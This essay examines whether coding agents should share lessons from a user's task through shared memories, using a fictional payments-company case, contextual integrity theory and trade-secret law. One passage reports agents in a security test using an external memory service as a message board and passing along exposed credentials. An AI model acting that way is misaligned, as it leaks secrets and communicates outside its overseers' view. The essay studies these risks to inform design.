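# Should a coding agent share what it learned on a user's task with others?

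## What a coding agent learns on a task and where it can write it

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks for someone by reading and changing code, running commands and using other tools. It often learns things that would save time on other tasks, such as a fault in a widely used library or a setting missing from a service's manual. An agent without a memory loses this knowledge when the session ends. Many agents can now write it down, and some can write it where other people's agents will read it. This may be a memory shared across a company or a public collection, such as cq, from the open-source AI company Mozilla.ai, or the one that the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow (2026) opened for agents in June. Unlike private notes, these shared records let others use what an agent learned while working for one party.

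### How an agent works and what it records

*How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes a language model that reads text and decides what to do next. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools and passes back the results. The agent works in a loop of gathering context, acting and checking. If a developer asks it to fix failing tests, it runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant files, edits the code and runs the tests again. Long tasks repeat this loop many times. *REM* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, describes agents that run unattended for hours and take hundreds of steps.

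The agent sees much more than the task it received. In a project directory, Claude Code can read every file, run any command the developer could run from the terminal, look through the recent history of changes and use outside services the developer has connected. This gives it access to logs, configuration files and test data.

The full record of the work is the agent's trajectory, which consists of the messages, the files it read, the commands it ran and their output. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plaintext file on the developer's machine and, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, keeps it for 30 days by default. Nothing in a trajectory separates what mattered from what the agent merely happened to open. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes reusable decisions as mixed in with task-specific identifiers,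 temporary file paths and long tool output.

### A failing batch job

Suppose a developer at a payments company asks an agent to repair a batch job, a program that works through a large number of records in one run. The job has started to fail. By the time it runs again, the agent has learned five things:

1. A release of a public library mishandles rate-limit replies, which are a service's way of refusing requests that arrive too fast.
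2. The company's risk-scoring service needs a 15-second timeout, and not the 5 seconds in its documentation.
3. A customer's name and account number appear in a log.
4. An obvious redesign of the job fails, which took two days of work to find out.
5. The developer wants short commit messages, the notes that accompany each saved change to the code.

The case is fictional. Its second item adapts a scenario from *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), Mozilla.ai's March proposal for cq. In Wilson's version, several agents at a financial technology company log the 15-second figure over six months, and the service needs the longer timeout only during batch processing. Here, one agent finds the figure on one task.

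A lesson is something an agent learned on one task and wrote down for use on another. The third item hardly qualifies, since no later task needs the customer's account number. It is on the list because it sits beside the useful material in the trajectory, and an agent that writes up the failure may well copy the log line as evidence. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of accident in *Who Remembers What?*. They planted private facts in the working directories of ordinary programming tasks, in files with neutral names (a half-filled loan application was named as a form), and checked whether the facts appeared in the agents' stored memories.

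### From trajectory to lesson

Agents make poor use of the whole trajectory from an earlier run, although handing it over is the simplest way to pass on experience. *REM* reports that they refer to only about a quarter of the identifiers in a raw trajectory, compared with half of those in a prose summary. Memory systems therefore have a model read the trajectory and write something shorter. *REM* turns each run into one document with parts for locating the problem, understanding it, fixing it and verifying the fix. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) classes such material as experiential memory, which carries repairs, failures and debugging records from one task to another. It distinguishes this from working memory, which maintains the current run.

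Other systems store much smaller units. In an example GitHub (2026) gives of its Copilot agents' memory, a reviewing agent notices the same version number in three files and stores a record with four fields: a subject, the fact that the three numbers must match, citations to the file and line of each number, and a reason for remembering the fact. Lesson 1 would fit this form, but its citations would point to the lines of the payments company's own code where the library misbehaved. A colleague's agent could use those citations to check the lesson, while an outsider could learn from them only how some of the private code is laid out.

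Copilot's agents write such records while they work. Wilson argues that an agent working on a problem often cannot tell what will prove interesting, so cq adds a command that reviews the session for things like repeated failures that led to a non-obvious fix, and suggests candidate records for the developer to edit, approve or dismiss. This review can also happen much later. In Anthropic's *Dreams*, a feature in research preview, a job reads an existing memory and 1 to 100 past session transcripts, then writes a new, reorganized memory. It leaves the old one untouched so that people can review the new one and discard it if they want. An entry in the new memory may draw on dozens of tasks, which makes it harder to say whose lesson it is.

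Which lessons are kept depends on how the memory system is designed. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier system for agents that browse the web, learns only from successful runs. A memory built that way would keep the final repair of the batch job but lose lesson 4, which arguably took the most work to learn.

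When an agent starts a task, the system searches the store and puts matching lessons into the prompt, the text the model reads before it acts. Copilot takes the most recent records for the repository (where the project's code is kept) and tells the agent to check the citations before relying on them. MIXUA, Wang and colleagues' system, stores each lesson with a description of the situation it applies to. It converts the descriptions and the new task into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the lessons whose numbers are closest to the task's. The second agent can repeat anything in the retrieved text to its own user without having access to the first session.

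### Who can read a stored lesson

The audience of a lesson is the set of people and agents who can read it. Wang and colleagues define it for an entry *e* as a set of user-agent pairs, and require that

Aud(*e*) ⊆ G(*e*) ∩ D(*e*).

G(*e*) is the set of pairs for which the lesson is valid, and D(*e*) is the set of pairs it can reach without exposing the user it came from. A lesson may go only to pairs in both sets.

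G is easy to identify for most of the five items. Lesson 1 is valid for anyone who uses that release of the library, lesson 2 for any agent at the company whose work calls the risk-scoring service, and lesson 5 for one developer. Lesson 4 is less clear, since it depends on how closely another system resembles this one. Even a personal preference can yield something useful to others. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each user's agent first updates a local collection, and the accepted edits then feed a shared pool. The shared entry indicates which preferences to look up, and the receiving agent finds the answer in its own user's memory. A colleague's agent would learn to check how its user likes commit messages, without learning that this developer likes them short.

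The difficulty is in D, and the definition covers only part of it because it protects only the user a lesson came from. If lessons 2 and 4 are sensitive, they are sensitive for the employer, whom the formula doesn't include separately.

MIXUA's four scopes depend on whether an entry stays with its user or goes to all users, and whether it stays with its agent or goes to all agents. The scope that covers one agent and all its users suits advice about quirks in how that agent calls its tools. For sharing, the number of people an entry reaches matters more than the number of agents, and the four scopes leave out teams and departments within companies. The table lists audiences from narrow to wide, with stores described in Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, GitHub's documentation for Copilot Memory and Wilson's proposal.

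| Audience | A store with roughly that audience |
|---|---|
| This user with this agent | Claude Code's auto memory: notes the agent writes for itself, on one machine |
| This user with any agent | Copilot's user-level preferences, which more than one of GitHub's agents can use |
| A team | Copilot's repository-level facts |
| The organization | cq's organization-level store |
| Everyone | cq's global commons |

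The labels don't always make clear who can read an entry. "Everyone" in MIXUA means every user in one deployment, which might be a single team or a platform with many customers. Copilot's repository-level facts are open to any user who has Copilot Memory for that repository, and on a public repository that could include many people outside the team. Even a user's own preferences, which may include direct quotations from the user, can be viewed by an administrator on GitHub's business plans. An administrator could therefore read Lesson 5 in the developer's own words, without the developer having expected it. GitHub made part of this clearer with a change announced in *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). The prompt that asks permission to store an entry now states whether it will be visible to the user alone or to all contributors.

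Promotion means copying a lesson from a store with a narrow audience to one with a wider audience. Wilson calls it a nomination rather than a move, because the organization keeps its copy whether the wider store accepts the lesson, merges it with others or rejects it. In Wilson's scenario, the agent first abstracts the lesson, which means rewriting it to remove company details and keep the general point. The agent removes the name of the risk-scoring service and writes that internal services may need three times their documented timeout during peak batch processing. A human reviewer then approves the public version. It leaves out the exact setting given in the company's version, but it still contains the ratio of 15 to 5 and gives an agent a reason to be suspicious of a documented figure.

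### Storing a lesson is not training a model

Writing, promoting and retrieving lessons do not change the model itself. A stored lesson is text that a person can open, correct or delete. Training, by contrast, adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and leaves no separate entry that anyone can find.

AI companies also control memory and training through separate settings. Claude Code's auto memory is on by default. Whether Anthropic trains on a session depends on the account. Consumers have a setting for it, and the company does not train on commercial customers' code or prompts unless they choose to provide them. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from April 24 the company would train on the interactions of individual Copilot subscribers and free users unless they opted out. Business and enterprise customers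 were unaffected. A payments company can therefore rule out training on its code and still have agents that write lessons every day, and a developer who switches memory off has not opted out of training.

Stack Overflow presents its collection for agents to AI laboratories as useful material for fine-tuning, a further round of training, so a published lesson may end up in a model.

### Who has a stake

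A principal is a person or organization whose instructions the agent acts on. In the example, the developer gives the task, while the employer pays for it and runs the risk-scoring service. There may also be a client if the company does the work for another firm whose code or data the agent opens. The platform operator, which supplies the agent and often the memory, sets its own rules. It also handles the session even if no one shares a lesson, because Claude Code has to send prompts and receive the model's output over the network.

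Other people have a stake but are not principals. The customer in the log gave the agent no instructions and probably doesn't know it exists. The public library's maintainers have an interest in lesson 1 because it concerns a fault in their product.

Copilot divides these stakes among several parties. Users can view and delete their own preferences, and repository owners can do the same with facts about their repository. But on business plans, the organization that pays for the license owns the preferences. Under those terms, lesson 5 belongs to the employer, even though it is the most personal of the developer's contributions.

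For each lesson, someone must decide what may leave the place where the agent learned it, and in what wording. The developer's agreement may be enough, or the employer, the client and the customer may have to agree too. A lesson's provenance record, the data on where it came from and who approved it, can also reveal who was involved. In Wilson's sample entry, this record includes an identifier for the proposer and the company address of the person who approved the first promotion. Sharing that record with the lesson would identify the company whose details the abstraction was meant to remove.

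## Privacy theory: does the information stay within the norms of its setting?

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) uses the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where people have hidden nothing. The theory also allows for disclosure. Tenants who show landlords proof of their finances lose no privacy, because both sides expect it. Similarly, the same lesson from a coding agent's task can be harmless when shared among colleagues but improper in a public collection.

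### The five parameters and the procedure

Nissenbaum describes every flow of information by its subject (whom the information is about), sender, recipient, type of information and transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). Nissenbaum argued in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) that a description is ambiguous if it leaves out any of these, citing two large surveys in which people judged short invented scenarios.

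The customer whose name and account number appear in the log gave these details to the payments company so that it could handle payments. If the agent copies the log line into a shared memory, the agent becomes the sender, and the recipients include staff who have nothing to do with that customer's account. The condition also changes, from use for a payment to use by anyone whose search finds the entry.

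Transmission principles can take many forms. Nissenbaum's book *Privacy in Context* (2010) lists confidentiality, need, entitlement, compulsion, reciprocity, notice, consent and sale. Consent need not come from the person the information is about. A parent may give it for a child, and some searches require a judge's warrant. An employer's approval of a public lesson and the customer's consent are therefore different transmission principles.

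In *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) found such principles by searching interviews with fitness tracker users for statements that an information flow was fine if some condition held. One user would give a doctor the data if the doctor needed it for treatment, while another insisted on deciding personally. A company could ask its developers to complete the sentence "Sharing this lesson is fine if...".

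To judge a new practice, Nissenbaum gives a procedure of nine steps. Suppose the agent proposes to publish lesson 2 in its exact form, with the name of the risk-scoring service and the 15-second timeout. The first five steps describe what would change:

1. State the practice as a flow of information: a fact about an internal service goes into a public collection.
2. Identify the setting: software work inside a payments company.
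3. Name the subject, sender and recipients: the company, the agent and everyone.
4. State the transmission principle: free use by any reader.
5. Find the existing norms and the departures from them: staff learn how internal services behave because their work requires it, and they keep it inside the company.

Step 6 is to reach a provisional finding, which here is that the practice breaches the norms of its setting. Step 7 is to consider harms and the effects on freedom, power and justice, step 8 is to consider the purposes of the setting, and step 9 is to recommend for or against the practice.

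The last three steps can overturn the provisional finding. Nissenbaum favors existing norms by default because they usually represent a settled compromise between many interests, but a new practice may replace them if it serves the setting's purposes better. For example, doctors must report certain diseases to health officials despite patient confidentiality. Nissenbaum accepts this because it serves the purposes of health care, not because other people's interests outweigh the patient's. Publishing the exact timeout can't be justified this way, because outsiders can't call the service.

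### The five lessons and two audiences

In the 2010 version, any change of actor, information type or transmission principle counts as a provisional violation. Almost every entry in a shared memory would fail that test, because storing a lesson adds recipients and allows use beyond the original task. A newer version by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, is easier to apply. A flow may conform to a norm, breach one, or fall into a lacuna, where no existing norm covers it. Only breaches and lacunae need further evaluation.

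The table applies these three outcomes to the payments company's lessons. In every row, the sender is the agent acting for the developer, and the lesson becomes available for later tasks. The judgments assume ordinary working norms at a software company, but a contract could be stricter.

| Lesson | Subject and type of information | Audience: the organization | Audience: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
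| 1. Fault in a public library | The maintainers' product; a technical fault | Recipient changes. Conforms: colleagues warn each other about faults. | Recipient changes. Conforms to the custom of reporting faults publicly, if the employer permits it and the entry contains no private code. |
| 2. The 15-second timeout | The company; internal operations | Recipient changes to staff who call the service. Conforms: they need the figure. | Recipient changes and the condition of confidence disappears. Breaches the norm that staff keep internal operations to themselves. |
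| 3. Customer's name and account number | The customer; identity and finances | Recipient changes, and access no longer depends on need. Breaches the norm that staff see customer data only for their work. | Recipient changes to strangers. Breaches the confidentiality the customer was promised. |
| 4. The failed redesign | The company and, indirectly, the developer; system design | Recipient changes. Conforms if the entry describes the design and not the developer's performance. | Recipient changes and confidence disappears. Breaches the norm on internal operations if the system is recognizable. |
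| 5. Short commit messages | The developer; a working preference | Recipient changes, and an instruction becomes a notice to colleagues. A small breach unless the developer agrees. | Recipient changes to people with no use for it. The same breach, with nothing gained. |

Sharing lesson 3 breaks the norms of its setting even inside the company, so the customer's details should be left out even for a narrow audience. Lesson 4 can become a different type of information even if its wording stays the same. A manager who reads that the agent and developer spent two days on a dead end may take it as evidence about the developer.

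Abstraction also changes the type of information. The public version of lesson 2 makes a general point about timeouts and no longer describes the company's service. Neither the norm on internal operations nor the custom of reporting faults in public software clearly covers it. The same is true of a general version of lesson 4. These two lessons most need an argument for publishing them.

When an agent records a lesson, it may also be unable to tell how widely the lesson should be shared. *MemoSync* (2026), a study of developers who reused agent memory across their own sessions and projects, found that a memory's content could be re-established when it moved to a new project, but its scope became clear only through later use. This favors giving a lesson a narrow scope at first and considering a wider one after other tasks have tested it.

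Information can also move between tasks without anyone having chosen a transmission principle for it. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents left notes in an external memory service during an internal security test in July 2026. Agents on other tasks found the notes and used the service as a message board, where they also passed along exposed credentials.

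### What several lessons reveal together

A lesson that passes this test can still cause a breach when combined with others. Nissenbaum compares such inference to a food chain, in which higher-order facts are derived from lower-order ones. In an example from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, a priest tells guests at a party that the first person to confess to him had committed murder. Another guest then greets the priest and mentions being the first person to confess to him. The guests can identify the murderer only by combining the two remarks.

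Suppose the payments company publishes four lessons between March and June:

- In March, that the software for connecting to a named fraud-screening supplier drops requests under heavy load.
- In April, the general version of lesson 2, about timeouts during peak batch processing.
- In May, a way to copy large account ledgers from one named database to another without losing decimal places.
- In June, a rounding fault in a public library for Brazilian instant payments.

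A reviewer who saw these entries one at a time would have little reason to stop any of them. But if all four have the same proposer identifier, a competitor can infer that one company buys from that supplier, runs large batch jobs, is replacing its database and may be about to enter Brazil. An approver's company address in the provenance record would also reveal the company's name. Removing the identifier and the address makes the inference harder, though similar wording or an unusual combination of products might still connect the entries.

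Nissenbaum rejects the assumption, which data companies often rely on, that permission to publish pieces of information includes permission to reveal what can be concluded from them. People were shocked that the retailer Target could work out which customers were pregnant, even though it already had their purchase histories. Nissenbaum suggests that the norms for information about pregnancy may even have to limit the use of data about vitamins and toiletries. In the same way, a secret plan to enter Brazil would restrict sharing the June lesson, even though the rounding fault itself isn't secret.

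If companies applied that rule to every possible inference, they would publish almost nothing, since even lesson 1 reveals which library the company uses. A more workable rule would restrict a lesson only when it helps reveal something the company wants to keep secret. Few companies hide their use of a common library, but many hide a launch, so the June lesson could wait until the Brazilian service opens.

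KC and colleagues describe a related problem, compositional privacy harm, in which each step is lawful and necessary for the outcome, but the whole chain violates the norms of the original setting and has a real effect on a person. In their example, a cancer survivor who has a legal right not to declare the diagnosis tells a chatbot about their fear of the cancer returning. The chatbot later helps with an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a health-related career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. A lesson abstracted from a user's task can likewise reveal sensitive information even after the sensitive words are removed.

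The definition covers only part of the payments case, because the harm is to a company and not every entry is necessary. A competitor could guess at the Brazilian plan from the June lesson alone. Somebody still has to review a proposed lesson by comparing it with those already published.

### Personal and corporate information

Most of the payments company's lessons are not about people, so a privacy theory may not apply to them. Nissenbaum (2007) presents contextual integrity as an account of the transfer of *personal* information, and the glossary defines the subject as a person, which the risk-scoring service is not.

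The descriptive part of the theory extends to companies fairly easily. Kumar and colleagues note that its actors can be organizations and committees as well as individuals. *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of agents in company workflows, applies the theory to cases where essential and sensitive business information appear together. The five parameters show why a timeout can be shared with a colleague but not a competitor, just as they show why a medical record can be shared with some people and not others.

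The moral part of the theory extends less well to companies. Nissenbaum defends privacy norms partly because they protect autonomy and political freedom, and a company has neither in the sense that a person does. Its interest in keeping the timeout private is commercial. It may also use confidentiality to hide something outsiders ought to know, such as a fault that loses their money. Breaching a corporate norm is therefore wrong only if there is a further reason, such as a promise, a contract or harm to the company. The theory applies unchanged to the customer in lesson 3.

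### Judging a practice that has no settled norms

People have had little time to develop expectations about agents that publish what they learn. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes the current rules for online agents as a patchwork modeled on older technologies. It proposes that agents tell the services they use whom they act for and why. That makes sense when an agent logs in to a service for a customer, but doing the same for published lessons would attach the company's name to each entry and make the entries easier to aggregate.

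Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, argues that evaluators fill such gaps by borrowing norms from another setting, and that their choice of setting decides the result. Nissenbaum compared web searches to searches in a library, where librarians keep readers' records confidential. Prégent replies that newspapers, magazines and television news are also public sources of knowledge, and their norm is open access. Under that norm, a search company that tracks its users might not depart from any existing practice, so evaluators would never get to the moral evaluation. Someone who wants agents to publish freely could likewise compare them to people answering questions on Stack Overflow.

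Nissenbaum partly answered this in 2019 by accepting that many new practices have no useful precedent. For these, an evaluator can describe the flow and go straight to interests, values and purposes. The glossary's procedure requires evaluation when no norm covers a flow (a lacuna), just as it does when a flow breaches a norm. An evaluator can still avoid this step by claiming that a lenient norm already covers the case.

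Prégent also holds that some technologies, such as the contraceptive pill and the World Wide Web, change the values of a setting so deeply that the theory can judge them only in retrospect. Publishing lessons doesn't seem to change values that deeply. Companies still want working software, clients still expect discretion, and everyone still depends on public libraries that somebody has to maintain. These purposes are enough to reject publishing the exact timeout and to favor reporting the library fault. They help less with the general version of lesson 4, where the company's interest in its two days of work conflicts with other people's interest in saving time.

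Scholars disagree about how much of the theory still applies to agents. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), some want to discard it because there are no well-defined norms to reason from, while others think the basic intuition is sound but the method of applying it has to change. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis (2025) predicts that contextual integrity would systematically favor companies that want more data if it became a legal standard, partly because companies can shift practices gradually until people come to expect them. Shared memories carry this risk, because if platform operators turn sharing on by default and developers get used to it, the default could become the norm by which people later judge sharing.

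### When several settings overlap

Suppose the payments company hired a consultancy, which hired a freelance developer for the job. The client expects confidentiality, the consultancy wants its staff to reuse what they learn, and the freelancer considers their working habits and technical know-how their own. When the agent stores a lesson, the norms of all three settings apply.

In Nissenbaum's procedure, the evaluator chooses a familiar setting, such as health care, and then checks for others nested within it, such as a teaching hospital. Kumar and colleagues add that an analysis may find several overlapping settings. Neither rule determines which norm takes priority when the client and the consultancy disagree.

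One option is to separate the settings technically. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving an assistant separate credentials for work and private life, so that services can block it from using work documents to fill in a personal form. This would help prevent the mixing of personal and professional information that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns about. It would help less with the freelancer's task, which belongs to the client, the consultancy and the freelancer at once.

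The agent could instead follow the strictest norm that applies. That would protect the client, but any party could then block the report of a fault in a public library. It seems better to give each party a veto only over what comes from its own systems, people or records. The client would decide whether to share the timeout and the failed redesign, and the freelancer would decide whether to share the commit messages. Once the agent had reproduced the library fault in fresh code, it could report the fault without any party's permission, unless a contract forbade it.

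### Rival analogies for the agent

To apply any of these norms, an evaluator has to know the role in which the agent sends information. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply contextual integrity to language models, notes that researchers may treat the agent as a sender without specifying its role. The agent can be compared to an employee, an outside consultant, an open-source contributor or a physician who publishes case reports, all of whom learn things in one place that would be useful in another. None of them may publish the customer's account number, and all may tell the people they work with about a faulty library. The analogies give different answers about publishing lesson 1 without being asked, and about the general versions of lessons 2 and 4.

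If the agent is like an employee, it can share technical lessons within the company but needs permission to publish them. Employees also take general skills with them when they change jobs, regardless of their legal duties to protect secrets. This part of the comparison fits badly because a person changes employers every few years and remembers imperfectly, whereas copies of one agent work for competing companies on the same day and can retrieve a stored entry word for word.

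An **outside consultant** is closer in that respect. Clients hire consultants partly for their experience with other clients, and expect their own details to stay private. By this analogy, the agent could reuse the general advice about timeouts at another company without asking each time. But clients know how a consultancy works when they choose it, and may refuse one that also serves a rival. A developer who starts a coding agent may not know it has a shared memory. The consultant's experience also stays within the consultancy, so the analogy supports reuse by the same platform better than publication to everyone.

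Comparing the agent to an **open-source contributor** gives the strongest case for publishing lesson 1. Users of a public software library benefit when others report faults, and those who never report any take without giving back. A good report contains a small example that reproduces the fault, which the agent can write from scratch without quoting the company's code. The analogy is little help with the company's own services and designs, because the contributor works on material that is already public.

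**Physicians** who write case reports start from confidential material, as the agent does. They describe one patient's illness to help strangers, normally after removing identifying details and getting the patient's agreement. Following this practice for the general version of lesson 4 would mean asking the company whose system it was, and the client too if the system belonged to someone else. The comparison weakens with volume, because a physician may write a few reports in a career, each read by an editor, while agents could propose thousands of lessons that together reveal more than any one of them does.

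Doctors also have a duty to report certain diseases to health officials, whether or not the patient agrees. The nearest equivalent for a serious fault in a software library would be a private report to its maintainers, who can repair it without learning which company's batch job failed. The comparison therefore gives little support for publishing the fault against the employer's wishes.

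## Trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements

The payments company could object to a lesson its agent had published by citing the norms of its trade, but a court would ask whether it had a legal right to keep the information secret. That right could come from a confidentiality agreement or from trade-secret law, which binds even people who haven't signed one. Data-protection law also applies if the lesson contains details about a person.

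### What counts as a trade secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The holder doesn't have to register it, and protection can last indefinitely. According to *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a trade secret also needs no human inventor or author, unlike a patent or copyright. A lesson that an agent wrote can therefore qualify.

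US companies can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and under state laws, most of which follow a model statute, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985). The federal definition, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers all kinds of business, technical and engineering information on two conditions:

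- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
- The information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act sets almost the same conditions. The directive's preamble excludes trivial information.

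In all three texts, secrecy depends on what people in the trade know. For example, the comments to the Uniform Act explain that a method of casting metal is not a secret if every foundry uses it, even if the public has never heard of it. Independent discovery is lawful, and several companies can hold the same secret. If a competitor's agent independently discovers that the obvious redesign fails, the payments company has no claim.

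A collection can be a trade secret even when its parts are not. The federal definition includes compilations, and the European one includes the precise way components fit together. Ropes & Gray considers structured libraries of prompts better candidates for protection than isolated prompts, and a company's shared memory resembles such a library.

### Reasonable measures, and the AI tool itself

The precautions don't have to be perfect. The comments to the Uniform Act give examples such as telling employees that a secret exists, limiting access to people who need it and controlling entry to the plant. Courts also consider confidentiality agreements, staff training and labels on documents, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Controlled disclosure to employees doesn't forfeit protection, so the company can store lesson 4 in a memory for its own engineers. But courts look at the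 precautions in force when the misappropriation happened. Mondaq's *The AI Knows Too Much* explains that a policy adopted after a disclosure gives no retroactive protection.

A coding agent raises a trade-secret issue even before it stores anything, because it sends what it reads to the company that runs the model. In January 2026, in *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Rebecca Trinidad's claim that OpenAI had taken frameworks she developed with ChatGPT. Trinidad had no lawyer. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that she had alleged no measures to keep the frameworks secret and had given them to OpenAI by developing them in ChatGPT. The court applied the Supreme Court's principle in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that disclosing a secret to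 someone with no duty to keep it ends the owner's right.

A month later, Judge Jed Rakoff held in *United States of America v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) that attorney-client privilege did not cover a criminal defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. One reason was that Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on users' inputs and disclose them to third parties.

IPWatchdog concludes that sharing information with a public AI platform without safeguards is legally the same as disclosing it to the world. The two rulings give that conclusion limited support, because Trinidad had alleged no precautions at all and Heppner's case was about privilege, but they do show that courts look closely at a platform's terms. Business terms that forbid training and disclosure work much like a confidentiality agreement with a consultant. IPWatchdog expects such terms to count as a reasonable measure,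 though probably not to be enough alone. As of its April 2026 article, no court had decided the point. A developer who uses a personal AI account to repair the batch job may weaken the company's trade-secret claim to lesson 4 before the agent has even written the lesson down.

### What publication destroys

Information stops being a trade secret once the people who could profit from it know it. According to the preamble to the European directive, the effects on the holder could be devastating because nobody can restore secrecy after publication. The holder can still claim damages from whoever disclosed the secret unlawfully, but can't stop other people from using the information if they played no part in making it public. Under the Uniform Act, a court may restrain the wrongdoer for a while after the secret has ended, but only to remove the head start gained through the wrongdoing.

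Deleting a lesson from a public commons may not keep it secret. *When Proprietary Code Escapes*, a guide from the law firm Venable prompted by the accidental release of more than 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source, warns companies not to confuse a takedown with recovery. A quick deletion might preserve a secret if no competitor had seen it yet. But other companies' agents may have retrieved the lesson and copied it into their own stores within minutes, and only the host's logs would show whether they had.

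Published lessons may also expose secrets they do not state. If an AI model can work out a secret from public sources, a court might decide that competitors could readily discover it and that the law no longer protects it. IPWatchdog found no reported decision on this. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics*, from March 2026, one lawyer expected the first answers within about six months. The payments company's four public lessons would be a good test. The company approved them, but together they pointed to a launch in Brazil, so it might lose legal protection for that secret.

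### General skill and an agent that works for competitors

Employers can't claim everything their staff learn at work. Courts in all fifty US states refuse to treat an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience as a trade secret (Hrdy 2019, *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox*). The European trade-secrets directive likewise gives employers no ground for limiting how employees use skills they gained honestly in the normal course of their jobs.

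The paradox in Hrdy's title is that the law encourages employers to share secrets with staff under safeguards, yet a secret loses protection if it becomes part of a worker's general skill. Courts excluded general skill from protection so that people could get better at their work and take that improvement to another job. On that reading, the exclusion covers some information that only one company has, if a worker needs it to continue in the profession. Hrdy finds that many courts now ask only whether outsiders know the information or the worker knew it before taking the job, so they overlook information that is secret to the company but still not protectable.

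The developer at the payments company may therefore leave with a greater distrust of documented timeouts. Taking the agent's memory file is riskier, because it may hold exact figures and designs as well as general advice. Memorizing those details would not make them free to use either. Courts once declined to protect secrets that a former employee had only remembered, but according to an article on FindLaw, they now protect memorized secrets too, and the difficulty is distinguishing those secrets from the employee's skill.

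No court appears to have decided whether the agent's vendor could rely on the same exclusion. The vendor's best argument would start from the information itself. If any competent engineer would have learned the lesson from the same work, an employer could not have claimed it against the engineer, and it seems odd that the employer could claim it against a machine.

However, the doctrine's purpose counts against the vendor, because it protects a person's ability to earn a living, and an agent has no career that a narrower rule would ruin. Forgetting is also easier for an agent than for a person. *Failures Are Valuable IP*, by Farella Braun + Martel, quotes Judge William Alsup asking in *Waymo v. Uber*, a dispute over self-driving cars, whether an engineer was supposed to have a frontal lobotomy before the next job. A company can delete an entry from an agent's memory, or keep one client's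 entries separate from another's, without damaging the agent's other abilities. The agent may also be working for a direct competitor the same day.

These differences seem strong enough that a vendor should not be free to share an agent's lesson merely because a person could have kept it. The vendor would have a better argument if it showed that people in the trade already know the lesson. The general version of lesson 2 probably passes that test, since experienced engineers know that a service under load can take longer than the time given in its manual.

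Some confidentiality agreements include a **residuals clause**, which lets the receiving party use what its staff remember unaided, often on condition that they did not memorize it on purpose. A software supplier may want one because its engineers see many clients' systems and can't trace where each idea came from. *Can't Get It out of My Head* (Murphy, 2023) similarly sorts remembered information into categories that include deliberate memorization, recall with or without acknowledging the source, and memories that people mistake for their own ideas.

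An entry in an agent's store is hard to describe as unaided memory, because it is written down and a provenance record may identify its source. A model trained on many such entries is more like an engineer who can't say where an idea came from, but a residuals clause, which covers what staff remember, was not written with a model's weights in mind. Parties who want the clause to cover or exclude agents would be wise to say so in the agreement.

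### Knowing what fails

Lesson 4 records that an obvious redesign of the batch job doesn't work. Lawyers call such information negative know-how, and it can be a trade secret. One example in the comments to the Uniform Act is long and expensive research proving that a process will not work, which could be of great value to a competitor. The Act dropped an earlier definition's requirement that the owner use the secret continuously in its business, which a company could hardly do with a design it had abandoned.

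Many debugging lessons have this form. They describe what someone tried and why it failed, and they are valuable because they save the next person time. A court might find that lesson 4 alone has too little economic value, because two days on a batch job is far less research than the comments describe. A store of several hundred such failures would have a stronger claim to trade-secret protection.

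The law firm Farella Braun + Martel reports that courts sometimes check whether a claimed negative secret would shut others out of a whole field. It imagines an assistant to Thomas Edison who knows of 10,000 things that don't work, and asks whether the assistant must try them all again for a new employer. The payments company could plausibly claim as a secret that one redesign fails with one database, but not that large batch jobs are hard to run in parallel. Abstracting a lesson therefore tends to take it outside trade-secret law, as long as the details really are gone.

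To sue, the company would also have to say exactly what the secret was. JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* reports a 2026 appeal in which the Seventh Circuit rejected a software company's claim. The court quoted the trial judge, who compared the company to a person who complains that an apple pie recipe was stolen but never identifies the recipe. A complaint that the agent had revealed "our architecture" would probably fail for the same reason. The company's best evidence might be the stored lesson, because it states the design and why it failed.

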